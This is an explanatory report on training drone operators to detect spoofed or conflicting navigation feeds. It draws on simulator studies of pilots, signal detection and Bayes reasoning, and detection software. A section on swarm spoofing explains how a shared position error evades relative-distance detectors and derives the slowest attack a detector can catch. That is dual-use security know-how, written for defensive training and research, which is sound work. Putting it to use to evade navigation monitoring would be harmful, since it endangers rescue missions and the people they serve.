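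The warning from C is, in practice, a false alarm. C's position is slightly less accurate for 20 seconds, but not enough to affect the search. A trainee who recalls C loses a third of the search for no reason. In a later run, the instructor could move this warning to after B's drift, to see whether a trainee who has just found one real fault distrusts everything.

Once the trainee suspects B, two commands that seem safe will make matters worse. If the trainee orders a hover, the autopilot will keep steering B west. An automatic return will land B west of the launch pad by a distance equal to the error at that point. The trainee has to switch to a control mode that does not use GNSS and fly B by its camera to a clear landing place.

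A trainee who withdraws drone B early will never see the jacket in that drone's video. The instructor then places the jacket under drone A, so that the exercise still ends with a find and the trainee can see what the early decision achieved.

### The scoring sheet and the debrief

The instructor fills in a sheet prepared before the exercise. It lists specific responses, such as reading the camera angle, because an observer can judge these more easily than whether the trainee had "good awareness".

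| Event | Correct response | Error to record |
|---|---|---|
| Warning from C | Compares C's video with the map within a minute and leaves C searching | Recalls C, or dismisses the warning without checking |
| Missing footbridge | Reports by 18:00 that B's video and map disagree | Does not mention it |
| Possible camera tilt | Reads the camera angle | Assumes that the camera is tilted |
| Tractor in two places | Uses the barn to decide which drone is wrong | Chooses a drone without checking a landmark |
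| Use of B's position | Tells the coordinator before 22:00 to disregard it | Passes on the jacket's coordinates |
| Recovery of B | Flies it by camera to a clear landing place | Orders a hover or an automatic return |
| Search map | Marks B's ground as unsearched from the last matching landmark onwards | Leaves the ground marked as searched |

If the trainee has already withdrawn B when an event is due, the instructor marks that line "did not arise" rather than failing the trainee. The last line is easy to overlook. The map will show B's lanes as searched, although B was filming other ground, and the walker could be lying in the area it missed. The trainee does not know that the drift began at 14:00, so the sensible place to restart the search is the last landmark that appeared in both the video and the map.

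Oser and colleagues recommend measuring both the outcome and the process that led to it. Suppose one trainee recalls all three drones at C's first warning. The rescue team never receives a wrong position, but the trainee has abandoned the search without finding the fault. Another trainee checks the camera, compares the tractor's two positions and reports the problem at 22:30, half a minute after sending the team the wrong way. The second trainee has a worse outcome but is much closer to mastering the skill, and needs to practise making the same checks sooner.

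The simulator can log commands and their times, but not what a trainee noticed. To find that out, an instructor can ask trainees to talk aloud or ask them short questions during the run. Rebensky and colleagues built such questions into their simulator. In the three-drone exercise, the instructor would have to ask about every drone, because a question about B alone would reveal the fault. The simulator's clock also needs checking, because early users of Rebensky and colleagues' simulator found problems with its time stamps. With such problems, an instructor could not tell whether a trainee had met a limit such as "by 18:00".

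Instructors also need practice in scoring. Baker and Dismukes (2002) treat training airline instructors to assess crews as a problem in its own right, and draw on research into how managers appraise staff. For the drone exercise, two instructors could score the same recording separately and then discuss every line where their scores differed.

The debrief works best if the trainee gives an account before seeing the ground truth, since it is hard to remember an honest uncertainty after learning the answer. The instructor can then replay B's true and reported tracks side by side and ask:

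- Where did you think B was at 17:00, and what were you basing that on?
- What could have explained the missing bridge, and how could you have checked each explanation?
- Why did you recall C, or leave it searching?
- Which other readings depended on B's position?
- Which ground would you search again, and why start there?
- If nobody had found the jacket, when would you have discovered the error?

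### Whether to warn the trainee

If an instructor announces a navigation fault before the exercise, the trainee has much less to work out. The best evidence on this comes from airline pilots. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* describes a 2013 experiment in which Casner, Geven and Williams tested eighteen pilots on an aerodynamic stall, low-level wind shear and an engine failure on take-off. Airline pilots practise all three emergencies, but they responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less correctly when the emergencies came as a surprise.

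Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots had been surprised, and they included that check in their own experiment. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls and other upsets in a simulator, then faced the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Half were warned the first time.

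To make the unwarned stall a surprise, the researchers told the pilots, as a cover story, that the second part of the session would be about illusions of movement, and asked them to attend to how a climb felt. When the stall began, the pilots were looking away from their instruments to rate their motion sickness on a scale near the throttles. Although they had practised the recovery procedure in the same session, they had significantly more trouble following it than when they expected the stall. Some of the difference may be due to distraction rather than surprise, but remote operators are also often looking elsewhere when something fails.

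In *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, all the airline pilots agreed that an unannounced stall had surprised them, and fewer than a quarter strictly followed the procedure from their briefing. Fewer than half kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped. These figures do not show how many would have done either if the stall had been announced, but they suggest that a briefing may not prepare pilots well.

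All these pilots faced an aircraft that was falling or about to fall. A drone that drifts off its lane gives its operator no such sudden cue, so the main risk is that the operator won't notice anything. The results support running some exercises without warning, but they don't show how much later an unwarned drone operator would discover a false position than a warned one.

For the three-drone search, the instructor could truthfully brief the trainee on battery planning and search coverage and leave out the navigation fault. A cover story like Landman and colleagues' will probably work only once, because trainees talk to each other. After the run, the instructor can ask the trainee how surprising the fault was. Questionnaires now exist for this, and *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used them with 26 professional pilots across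 eight simulated flights.

Trainees can also learn a routine for the moment of surprise. NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a Dutch study for EASA, tested one with 40 volunteer pilots from the airline KLM. The pilots collected information better after an unexpected event when they applied the routine. Classroom teaching followed by coached simulator practice worked better than classroom teaching alone, but NLR concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the effect to last. KLM helped to develop the routine and supplied the pilots, so a trial elsewhere would be more convincing.

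### Practising the same fault in different forms

A trainee who has flown the footbridge scenario twice will look for the footbridge, even without a warning. Researchers in the Netherlands tested what happens when practice is less predictable. They had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated light twin-engined aircraft, unfamiliar to most of them, for about half an hour. Each pilot flew 14 short runs with either an engine or a rudder failure.

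Ten pilots completed all the runs of one type before starting the next, with little variation, and the instructor told them beforehand what would fail and how to respond. The other ten flew the types in mixed order, and the wind, the timing and the side or severity of the failure changed from run to run. They heard only that something would go wrong before the first run of each pair, then learned what it was and how to respond before the second.

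All 20 pilots then flew a circuit at an unfamiliar airport. The right engine gradually lost power during take-off, the left engine faltered briefly, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

In this test, the varied group managed power and speed better and found the events easier to understand, though they did not name the failures significantly faster. During practice they had been slower to identify the rudder failures, so an instructor who judged the two programmes by how smoothly practice went would have chosen the less effective one.

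A second test in the same experiment gave pilots a false airspeed reading, which fell a further knot below the true airspeed every second after lift-off. Pilots could detect the error by comparing the reading with the aircraft's pitch, vertical speed, ground speed or the feel of the controls. Those who identified the fault took an average of 118 seconds after varied practice and 136 seconds after predictable practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One pilot in the varied group never identified it.

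Varied practice with engines and rudders did not clearly help pilots recognise a false instrument reading. With so few pilots, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and it tested them soon after half an hour of practice rather than months later. But the safest assumption for drone training is that operators need varied practice with false feeds specifically, since practice with other kinds of surprises may not help.

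In the three-drone exercise, the instructor could change the affected drone, the direction of the drift, the landmark and the time of onset. Some runs should have a different cause for the same symptom. In one, the camera really has stayed tilted. In another, a flood has washed the footbridge away, so the video and B's position are both right and the map is out of date. Trainees who have learned only to treat a missing bridge as a sign of spoofing will misdiagnose both.

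### Partial and intermittent faults

Many exercises use a much cruder fault. In the Marine Corps Gazette (2022), Major Spencer Waters, a Harrier pilot, argued that US Marines train mostly for the complete loss of GPS. For example, helicopter and tiltrotor crews practise low-level navigation without it. He wrote that real jamming is incremental and intermittent, and degrades systems only temporarily. Marines therefore get little practice in telling jamming from spoofing, or in deciding when to stop trusting an instrument that still appears to work.

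Waters wanted more of this training done in simulators, because live jamming takes a long time to approve and is tightly limited in power and time. But he complained that the simulators did not reproduce what enemy jammers do to an aircraft's displays, so training officers resorted to switching GPS off. His article is an opinion piece and contains no data on how Marines perform after either kind of training, but he does identify a real difference in the task. A crew whose GPS is switched off knows at once that it must navigate another way and practises doing so, while a crew whose GPS comes and goes must first decide whether to believe it, and may have to decide again a minute later.

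In an intermittent version of the search, B's position could disappear for 20 seconds, then return correctly. Two minutes later it would disappear again and return with a 60 m error and no warning. The first recovery encourages the trainee to accept the second. The correct response is to compare the video with a landmark each time the position returns, which takes a few seconds. A trainee who has only practised with GPS off has had no reason to learn this check.

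The speed of a drift is another way to set the difficulty. At 0.5 metres a second, the footbridge disappears from B's picture if B crosses it more than about two minutes after the fault begins. At 5 metres a second, the same change takes 12 seconds, and the navigation software may raise an alarm. But very slow drifts are not always the best training. A drift of 0.05 metres a second would move B only 36 m by the end of the exercise, so the bridge would stay in the picture, somewhat off centre, and the instructor could hardly blame a trainee for missing the drift.

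### How often, how busy and how difficult

If every run contains a false position, a trainee can score well by distrusting all the drones. Pilots are already more inclined to judge a situation abnormal in a simulator than in flight, according to research cited in *Research on Flight Training Optimization with Instrument Failure*. Some runs should therefore contain no fault, and the score should count unnecessary recalls as well as missed errors.

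A realistic failure rate is impractical in training. If a false position occurred on one flight in 200, a trainee would need 200 runs, on average, to see it once. A course of ten runs might instead have a false position in three, some other fault in three and no fault in four. Faults are far more common in such a course than at work, which may affect how much operators trust the drones afterwards.

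Instructors should increase workload separately from the difficulty of the fault. If a trainee misses the footbridge even when the coordinator in the example stays silent at 16:00, the trainee probably does not know how to compare the feeds. A trainee who misses it only when the radio is busy has trouble dividing attention. An instructor who makes the drift slower and the radio busier in the same run cannot tell which problem caused the miss.

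Trainees differ in what they find demanding, so the instructor should measure workload as well as set it. *Workload Capability Training in an Interactive Synthetic Environment* (Schlessel, 2021) measured the workload of US Marine squad leaders in simulated exercises, one of which included a drone's video feed. It combined a questionnaire with measurements of pupil size, skin conductance and the interval between heartbeats. A drone school could use the questionnaire alone.

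A sensible sequence starts with an announced, fast drift and a quiet radio, so that trainees learn what a false position looks like and which commands to avoid. Instructors can then add slower drifts, unannounced faults and extra work one at a time. The Dutch pilots had years of flying experience, so their results do not show that complete beginners should start with surprises.

Software can choose the starting point. In *An Adaptive Training Prototype for Small Unmanned Aerial System Employment*, Durlach and Dargue describe a program for US soldiers that tests what each student knows, then gives tailored lessons before the student applies them in scenarios. It works without an instructor, which is convenient for learning procedures, but the reasons a trainee gives for withdrawing drone B would be harder for a program to judge.

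### New systems and scenarios written by AI

In Poland, the company SIM Factor and the Air Force Institute of Technology (ITWL) are building a simulator for training drone operators. According to Halldale's *Training Drone Operators to Handle the Unexpected*, it will let instructors choose the terrain and weather, then introduce an unexpected event during the simulation and watch how the operator responds. The developers intend it for firefighters and rescuers, border guards, police, armed forces and businesses.

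The project runs from October 2026 to March 2029 on a budget of 11.38 million złoty, including 6.28 million from the European Union. It has no results yet, and Halldale does not mention false or conflicting feeds among the planned events. A control for adding surprises covers only part of the event-based approach, which also requires the instructor to decide in advance what a good response would be and the system to record whether the operator gave it.

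Writing enough varied scenarios by hand takes time. A language model could produce fifty versions of the three-drone search in minutes, with different valleys, radio calls and innocent explanations, but a small change can ruin the exercise. If the model moves the search to featureless heath, drone B's video will no longer contradict the map, and the trainee will have no way to detect the failure.

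Exercise staff often keep their planned events in a spreadsheet or an ordinary document, where software cannot easily catch such a mistake. Researchers have developed machine-readable formats that specify the conditions a trainee needs to practise a skill, including limits on place and time, and how to assess the result. For the search, the conditions might require a mapped landmark on B's lane between two and four minutes after the drift begins, and a working camera-angle reading. A program could then reject any generated scenario that did not meet them, before an instructor reviewed the rest.

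No published experiment appears to have measured whether drone operators learn more or less from scenarios written by AI than from those written by an instructor. A fair comparison would give both groups the same practice time and then test them on a false feed that neither had seen. Counting the scenarios an AI can write, or asking instructors whether they look realistic, would not show how much operators learn from them.

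## How operators detect feeds that disagree

In the three-drone search, a trainee must notice a missing footbridge, rule out a tilted camera and work out which drone is reporting a false position. Few experiments have tested that whole sequence. In some experiments, participants learn at the start that something may be wrong and are tested on how well they judge whether it is. They therefore skip what may be the hardest part, which is noticing a possible problem without being warned.

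### From a mismatch to a decision

The full task has five steps, and an operator may have to go round them more than once:

1. Notice that two feeds do not fit together, or that a feed does not fit what the platform should be doing.
2. Find a feed that does not share a source with the suspect one.
3. Compare the two at a place or moment where a true and a false reading would look different.
4. Decide which explanation fits best, including dull ones such as an old map.
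5. Act without relying on the suspect feed, and tell anyone who has used it.

Suppose an operator on shore is supervising an uncrewed survey boat in haze. The chart shows the boat 200 m from a harbour wall, but a dark shape in the video looks much closer. The port's traffic display shows the same position as the chart, but this adds no evidence if the display relies on the boat's own position broadcasts, which come from the same GNSS receiver. The radar measures distance without GNSS, and it shows something solid 80 m away.

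If the measured distance to the wall is 120 m shorter than the chart shows, the GNSS position may be false, or a barge may be moored 120 m in front of the wall. The operator can tell which by measuring the distance to a beacon on the opposite side of the boat. If the boat is 120 m nearer the wall than the chart shows, it must also be 120 m farther from the beacon, whereas a barge would not change the distance to the beacon. If the GNSS position is wrong, the operator has to steer the boat clear by compass and radar.

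Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, use Stefano Grazioli's 2004 model of how people detect deception on the internet. In this model, a person notices a cue that contradicts their expectations, thinks of possible explanations, tests each one and combines the results into an overall judgement. The model implies that people can detect deception only if it is among the explanations they think of. A pilot who considers only broken instruments can test carefully and still reach the wrong answer, and years of experience with broken instruments may make this more likely.

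### Comparing the camera with the map

A team at Duke University ran the most direct test of this skill with drones. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 34 supervised simulated drones, some of which were targeted by GPS spoofing. Each participant completed a tutorial and an 18-minute practice session, then ran two 18-minute missions, one with three drones and one with six. They had to route the drones around hazard areas that appeared and vanished at random, and count road junctions in the video whenever a drone reached a target.

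When an attack began, the drone turned 30 to 60 degrees away from its course while the map showed a false position. A notice warning of a possible attack appeared 10 to 20 seconds later. Each participant received 15 notices over the two missions, eight real and seven false. Participants could open the drone's video, compare it with the map and, if necessary, steer the drone towards a more distinctive place. If they decided the attack was real, they took control of the drone and sent it home. Otherwise they let it carry on.

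Participants correctly identified 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alerts. They judged every alert correctly in 23 of the 72 missions and scored above 80% in another 24. But 12 participants, a third of the group, lost at least one drone through a wrong judgement. The Duke team gives the share as 17%, which is 12 divided by the 72 missions.

Doubling the number of drones did not measurably reduce the accuracy of these judgements, but it raised average hazard-area damage from 9.6 to 31.4 points. Participants may have stayed accurate on the security checks by neglecting the drones' routes. Those who spent more time counting junctions judged fewer alerts correctly, as did those who took longer over the checks. The Duke team reads the second result as a sign that early detection is better. A simpler explanation is that difficult cases take longer and produce more mistakes. If so, telling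 operators to hurry would not help.

*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, by Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, reports what participants looked at in 641 of these comparisons. They used road patterns, such as an unusual junction, in 59% of the comparisons and were wrong in 15% of those cases. They used changes of terrain, such as a coastline, in 24%, with an error rate of about 20%, and buildings and other landmarks in the rest, with an error rate of 19%. Participants chose what to look at, so the error rate for roads may be lower partly because people used roads where they were distinctive.

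The same group later looked for patterns in the order of participants' actions (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019, *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*). They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers unseen stages of a task from a sequence of visible actions. They found two dominant strategies, but no significant difference in how often each led to the right answer. Instructors therefore have no good reason yet to insist on either strategy, although an odd-shaped junction is a sensible thing to look for first.

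The experiment covers only the middle of the five steps. The alert told participants which drone to check, so they didn't have to notice the problem themselves. The video was always genuine, so they never had to work out which of the two feeds was false. An attacked drone also went off course quickly. At 10 metres a second, a drone flying 45 degrees off course is about 140 m to one side after 20 seconds, whereas drone B in the three-drone search takes almost five minutes to drift that far. Participants could also respond easily, because the command to send the drone home still worked.

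The experiment also did not test training. The participants had no formal instruction beyond the tutorial and practice, and there was no trained group to compare them with. The Duke team expects that teaching better search strategies would raise scores. Participants with more video-game experience judged alerts more accurately, and the two who played every day made no mistakes. But two people are too few to show much, and gamers may differ from others in ways that a course would not change.

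### How much a judgement of "attacked" is worth

A hit rate of 78% says little without the false-alarm rate, because an operator who called every alert real would score 100%. Participants called 16% of the false alerts real. (The Duke team's own labels may confuse readers here: it calls the missed attacks "false positives" and the false alerts that participants believed "false negatives", the reverse of normal usage.) Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of how well people can tell the cases apart:

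d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. Since z(0.78) is 0.77 and z(0.16) is −0.99, d′ is about 1.8. Guessing gives a d′ of zero, while 1.8 corresponds to about 81% correct answers when attacks and false alerts are equally common and the operator has no bias toward either answer. These are group averages, so individual operators will have done better or worse.

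The measure is useful because operators can miss fewer attacks by accepting more false alarms, without getting any better at telling attacked drones from healthy ones. If the bell-curve model holds, an operator with the same d′ who caught 95% of attacks would also wrongly flag about 45% of healthy drones. One who flagged only 1% of healthy drones would catch about 29% of attacks. A trainee who catches more attacks after a course may therefore just have become more willing to suspect an attack.

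Even a good d′ gives no guarantee that a particular judgement is right, because that also depends on how common real attacks are. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a drone is under attack once the operator has judged that it is:

P = Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p))

H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the share of alerts that are real. In the experiment, p was 8/15, or 53%. An operational system might have a far higher share of false alerts. The table applies the participants' hit and false-alarm rates to 1,000 alerts in each case.

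| | 53% of alerts are real | 1% of alerts are real |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 533 | 10 |
| Attacks the operator catches | 416 | 8 |
| False alerts the operator believes | 75 | 158 |
| Chance that a judgement of "attacked" is right | 85% | 5% |
| Attacks the operator dismisses | 117 | 2 |

The operator is equally skilled in both columns. In the right-hand column, there are so many false alerts that mistaking 16% of them for real ones produces far more errors than the eight real attacks. An operator who recalled a drone after every alert they judged real would be wrong 19 times out of 20, and would probably soon stop recalling drones.

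A judgement of "attacked" raises the probability of an attack from 1% to 5%, which justifies a second check more easily than a recall. Each such judgement multiplies the odds by H/F, which is about 4.9. A second check with the same result would raise the probability to about 19%, and a third to about 54%. These figures hold only if the checks are independent. An operator who looks at the same junction three times will mostly repeat the first judgement, including any error in it.

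### When several drones agree

A second drone may provide independent evidence, and some proposed defences for drone swarms rely on this. Each drone measures its distance to its neighbours by radio, and software compares those distances with the ones calculated from the drones' GNSS positions. If a spoofer has moved one drone's reported position by 50 m, the two sets of distances no longer match.

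Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, examine spoofing that shifts all the drones' reported positions together. If drones A and B are really at x₁ and x₂, and the attack adds the same error b to both, their reported positions are x₁ + b and x₂ + b. Subtracting one from the other gives x₁ − x₂, the same result as without an attack, so no comparison of the drones' relative positions can reveal the error. In 60 simulated attacks, one existing type of detector raised an alarm once (1.7%). Its threshold allowed false alarms in 5% of normal runs, so the absence of an alarm did not indicate whether an attack was under way.

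In the three-drone search, the trainee learns that something is wrong because drones A and B report the same tractor 180 m apart. If the spoofer had shifted both drones' reported positions 180 m east, they would have agreed about the tractor, and the trainee could have found the error only by checking the barn's position on the map. A trainee who settles disagreements by majority vote would do even worse, trusting the two spoofed drones over the one with a correct position.

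Park and Yoo tested this only in simulation, using software to give every drone exactly the same error. They cite a theoretical result that one transmitter can shift up to nine receivers by exactly the same amount, and that an attacker would need several coordinated transmitters to shift more. Fleets of three or six drones fall within that theoretical limit. But a real attacker would have to capture every receiver at once, and nobody has shown how often that happens to drones in the field.

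A reference outside the swarm that does not use GNSS, such as a camera view of a landmark with known coordinates, exposes the shared error. One drone with such a reference is enough to reveal a common shift. When several drones had references, Park and Yoo could also work out the drones' true positions. In their simulations, eight drones had drifted about 10 m, and four of them had references. The method located the other four with a median error of 0.39 m.

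The outside reference has errors of its own, and these limit how slow an attack it can catch. Let the reference drift at up to γ centimetres a second over a period T, while the attack starts at time tₛ and shifts the positions at speed v. To avoid false alarms, the detector has to tolerate a discrepancy of γT. In the worst case the reference drifts in the same direction as the attack and hides another γT of it. The attack's total shift, v(T − tₛ), must therefore exceed 2γT before the alarm sounds, which gives a minimum detectable speed of

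v* = 2γ / (1 − tₛ/T)

If the reference drifts at 1 cm a second and the attack starts a quarter of the way through the run, v* is about 2.7 cm a second. Random noise added another 1.3 cm a second in the simulations. At the combined speed of about 4 cm a second, an attack would move the swarm only 2.4 m in the last minute of an 80-second run, which few operators would care about. The hidden error could become much larger over a long flight with a poor reference.

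A map can also mislead an operator about every drone at once. If it is misaligned by 50 m, all the videos will be offset from it by 50 m, as they would be if a spoofer had shifted the whole group. Park and Yoo found the same ambiguity when all their references shared an error, and resolved it by adding a different kind of reference. An operator might compare a drone's reported position with the direction from which a ground antenna receives its signal, if the difference is large enough for the antenna to measure.

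### When no alert comes

Every attack in the Duke experiment came with an alert. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when the alert fails to appear. They put 32 Air Force officers through eight missions with a simulated uncrewed ground vehicle. An automated aid called the Sentinel watched for cyber-attacks, but it missed some and sometimes raised false alarms. The researchers rated how desirable each officer's response was and measured how long it took.

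The officers handled false alerts better than missed attacks. They gave highly desirable responses to false alerts 95.3% of the time. When an attack was missed, they became more suspicious without prompting, looked for more information and took longer to respond, but their decisions varied widely. The researchers classed 17.2% of these responses as less desirable and 21.9% as over-reliance on the system. If the eight missions were divided evenly among the four combinations of attack and alert, each combination produced 64 responses. In that case, 14 responses to missed attacks showed over-reliance, and three responses to false alerts fell short of highly desirable.

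Gay's work draws on a theory of suspicion that Philip Bobko and colleagues proposed in 2014. In this theory, suspicious people are uncertain, actively try to explain what they see, and think that somebody may intend harm. This perceived possibility of malicious intent separates suspicion from ordinary doubt about a machine. An operator who doubts a GNSS reading might wait for it to recover, while one who suspects an attacker will also ask what else the attacker could have changed.

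An alert alone did not make the officers more suspicious, but an alert combined with a real attack did. *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay's 2017 dissertation, suggests that the alert prompts operators to look more widely, and that they become suspicious if they find something. Operators ought to use alerts this way. This also explains why a missing alert is a problem, since without one operators search only if they happen to notice something themselves.

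Officers who were more suspicious performed worse, but suspicion may not have been the cause, because confusing missions would make people both suspicious and likely to choose badly. The evidence on speed is also unclear. Gay and colleagues report that officers responded more slowly when they were suspicious, but Gay's dissertation reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which taken literally means that more suspicious officers responded faster.

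For training, the result argues for including attacks that the software misses, so that trainees do not learn to wait for an alert.

### How pilots respond to false instruments

In three simulator studies of crewed aircraft, pilots who received false information had more instruments to check than most drone operators have. The pilots in all three studies made decisions alone, without the second pilot an airliner would carry.

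Gontar and colleagues had 21 pilots fly an approach to Munich by hand. For ten of them, the needle pointing to a radio beacon suddenly swung round, as it does when an aircraft passes overhead, although the beacon was still eight nautical miles away. The other eleven flew without an attack. The pilots were supposed to turn 3.8 miles before the beacon, so a pilot who believed the false needle would think the turn was overdue. Pilots could tell from other beacons that the needle was wrong. Everyone flew the approach once with no warning and once after a controller said the aircraft might be under cyber-attack. The table gives the number who turned at the right place.

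| | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Needle attacked | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| No attack | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The warning helped when it was true and did about as much harm when it was false. Overall, 15 of 21 pilots turned correctly with a warning and 15 of 21 without. The numbers are too small for the warning's effect to be statistically significant in either group, but taken at face value, they suggest that such a warning would do more good than harm only if at least about half of all warnings were true. With the 1% in the earlier example, it would mostly mislead unaffected pilots.

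The warning also did not name a system, and Gontar and colleagues barred the pilots from asking the controller for details. Afterwards, pilots said they wanted to know which parts of the aircraft were affected and what the consequences might be. The researchers recommend alerts that state the affected system and how certain the threat is. For a drone operator, an alert such as "drone B's position may be false" at least indicates which comparison to make.

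Checking added to pilots' workload even when they were not under attack. They rated their workload at 24 out of 100 in normal flight and 37 after a false warning. Pilots under attack rated theirs at 42 with a warning and 49 without one. The share of looking time that pilots spent on the instruments showing speed, height and attitude fell from about 60% in normal flight to 35% during an unannounced attack. Similarly, a drone operator who investigates one aircraft takes attention away from the others.

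*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports a Florida study of 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna. In one flight, false guidance led towards the wrong airport. A pilot could catch this error by comparing two screens, because the researchers could not falsify the simulator's map. In another flight, false guidance led towards the wrong one of two parallel runways in poor weather, and the displayed speed was too high. In the third, the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off.

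Beginners took an average of 52 seconds to respond, intermediate students 47 and advanced students 42. The reported significance test for this difference is doubtful because it uses the critical value for comparing two groups with six observations in total, and the study had three groups and 30 pilots. More experienced pilots also had fewer failures and dangerous outcomes, such as a steep dive to regain speed that the aircraft had never lost. They were more likely to call a controller when unsure, which provides a cross-check if the controller can see the aircraft on radar.

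All the students seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Durieux and colleagues treat this as a lack of awareness of spoofing, which may be right for the flight to the wrong airport but is harsh for the two flights with false speeds. A Cessna measures airspeed from air pressure, so GPS spoofing would not normally change the reading, and a pilot who suspected the airspeed instrument was reasoning sensibly from the cues provided.

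Durieux and colleagues also report that many pilots showed confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supported their first idea. One analyst assigned the bias labels by watching behaviour, such as whether a pilot started an engine-failure procedure. But a pilot who does so when the speed drops to zero might be biased or might be dealing with the most urgent possibility first. The researchers acknowledge that they had not validated the labels, so the labels cannot be used to tell how common any bias was.

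Airline pilots made more use of independent checks in an Oxford study. For *Safety vs. Security* (2019), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues recruited 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 and simulated three attacks. The pilots knew the study was about cyber-attacks, but not what would happen or when.

One attack moved the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, so that it led to the runway's far end. Aircraft following it were about 107 m too high. Pilots could check their height independently using the lights beside the runway, which show two red and two white when the approach is correct and four white when it is much too high. Twenty-six pilots broke off the landing, at 930 feet on average, just over a minute before touchdown. The other four could see the runway well enough to land anyway.

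Many of the 26 pilots acted safely without knowing what was wrong. Eight worked out that only the vertical guidance was false and kept using the sideways guidance from the same landing system. Eleven stopped using the whole system because they could not identify the fault. Airline pilots can safely do this without a diagnosis because breaking off a landing is nearly always safe. Remote operators may not have a similarly safe option, since the obvious choices, hovering and returning home, can depend on the false position.

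The other two attacks produced false alarms. In one, a ground-proximity warning to pull up came on shortly before landing, and 20 of the 30 pilots obeyed it. On their next approach, 11 of those 20 switched the warning system off, eight landed despite the warning and one pulled up again. In the third attack, the collision-avoidance system reported aircraft that did not exist. Pilots must obey its instructions within seconds, which leaves almost no time to look for other evidence. Twenty-six of the 30 eventually reduced its alert level, usually after four or five instructions, and 11 of them put it on standby, which stops it from detecting other aircraft.

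Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues reported in *A View from the Cockpit* (2020) that in each of the three attacks, at least a third of the pilots switched off the affected system entirely. By then most had good reason to think the alarms were false. But a pilot who has turned off collision warnings will not be alerted to real aircraft nearby, so an attacker can remove that protection just by causing false alarms.

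Of the 30 pilots, 28 thought simulator training for such attacks could be valuable, although they were answering the person who had run the session. Some also warned that it could teach pilots to ignore or distrust their systems. An exercise based on the collision attack would need to include some real aircraft among the false ones, so that pilots who switch the system off would miss genuine warnings.

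### Whether to leave detection to software

Given these results, a designer might reasonably ask whether software should do the detecting instead. Software can compare every feed from every drone many times a second, without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in operators. Mobility Engineering Technology's *New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks* describes an Australian detector that was tested on a replica of a US Army ground vehicle. The detector was 99% successful at preventing attacks on the vehicle's communications, with a false-positive rate below 2%. Both figures are far better than those of the Duke participants, though the attacks were of a different kind.

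By Bayes' rule, even accurate detection software can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector with a 99% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate examines 100,000 samples of a vehicle's data, 100 of which contain an attack. It will catch 99 attacks and raise 1,998 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms will be real, and a person or another system will have to sort them from the false ones.

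If an operator checked each alarm as accurately as the Duke participants, and made mistakes unrelated to the software's, the operator would confirm 77 of the 99 real alarms and 320 of the false ones. About 19% of confirmed alarms would then be real, up from 5% without the check. But 23 attacks would be missed with this check, compared with one by the software alone. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on what the alarm triggers. The software should probably switch to another sensor at once if doing so is harmless, but a human check looks more attractive before abandoning a search for a missing person.

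The case for having people do the visual comparison is weaker than it once was. The Duke team justified using operators partly by the limited performance of automatic methods for locating a drone from its surroundings. In one of Park and Yoo's simulations, however, software used a drone's camera to track its drift to within 4 to 7 cm while known landmarks were in view, but failed outside that area. They also built a monitor that looked for small, persistent discrepancies between GNSS and the motion sensors. It detected all 20 slow attacks at each speed they tried, none of which triggered the autopilot's own alarms. It also gave a false alarm in one of ten normal flights, and it could not determine the drone's true position.

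None of these studies compared operators and software on the same feeds, so they cannot show which is better overall. They do support having software compare the feeds continuously, because no operator can watch six videos and six map positions at once. The operator can add knowledge the software may lack, such as that a rescue team has just moved its vehicle. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), a University of Virginia project report, makes this argument for drone pilots who must choose how to recover from an attack. It also proposes simulator practice in staying suitably suspicious when no alert has appeared.

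Designers then have to decide whose judgment prevails when the operator and the software disagree. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a software copilot built for a simulated air taxi flying among tall buildings, which can make GPS unreliable. The copilot compares the GPS position with those from a laser scanner and motion sensors. If the GPS position is the outlier, it alerts the pilot and offers a corrected position, which the pilot can accept or reject. The researchers used formal verification, a mathematical check of the design, to prove that the system would not change sensors if the pilot disagreed. The pilot can therefore overrule a wrong correction, but can also keep a false GPS position by mistake. The researchers left the case of a pilot who responds late or not at all for future work.

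Researchers are still studying how to present the evidence to operators. According to the University of Michigan's *Vehicle Controls & Behaviors* page, a project that began in 2025 is developing displays to help operators of autonomous ground vehicles detect and diagnose attacks on the vehicles' perception systems without being overloaded.

Elfar and colleagues propose that software also choose when the operator checks. They model a mission as a game in which an attacker can push the drone slightly off each planned move, slowly enough to avoid automatic detection. To predict where an operator would notice a false position, they asked people to rate how similar pairs of map locations looked and trained a program on the ratings. The software then plans the drone's route and requests checks where a false position should be obvious, while limiting the operator's workload. For example, it might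 request a check above a star-shaped junction rather than above a grid of identical streets.

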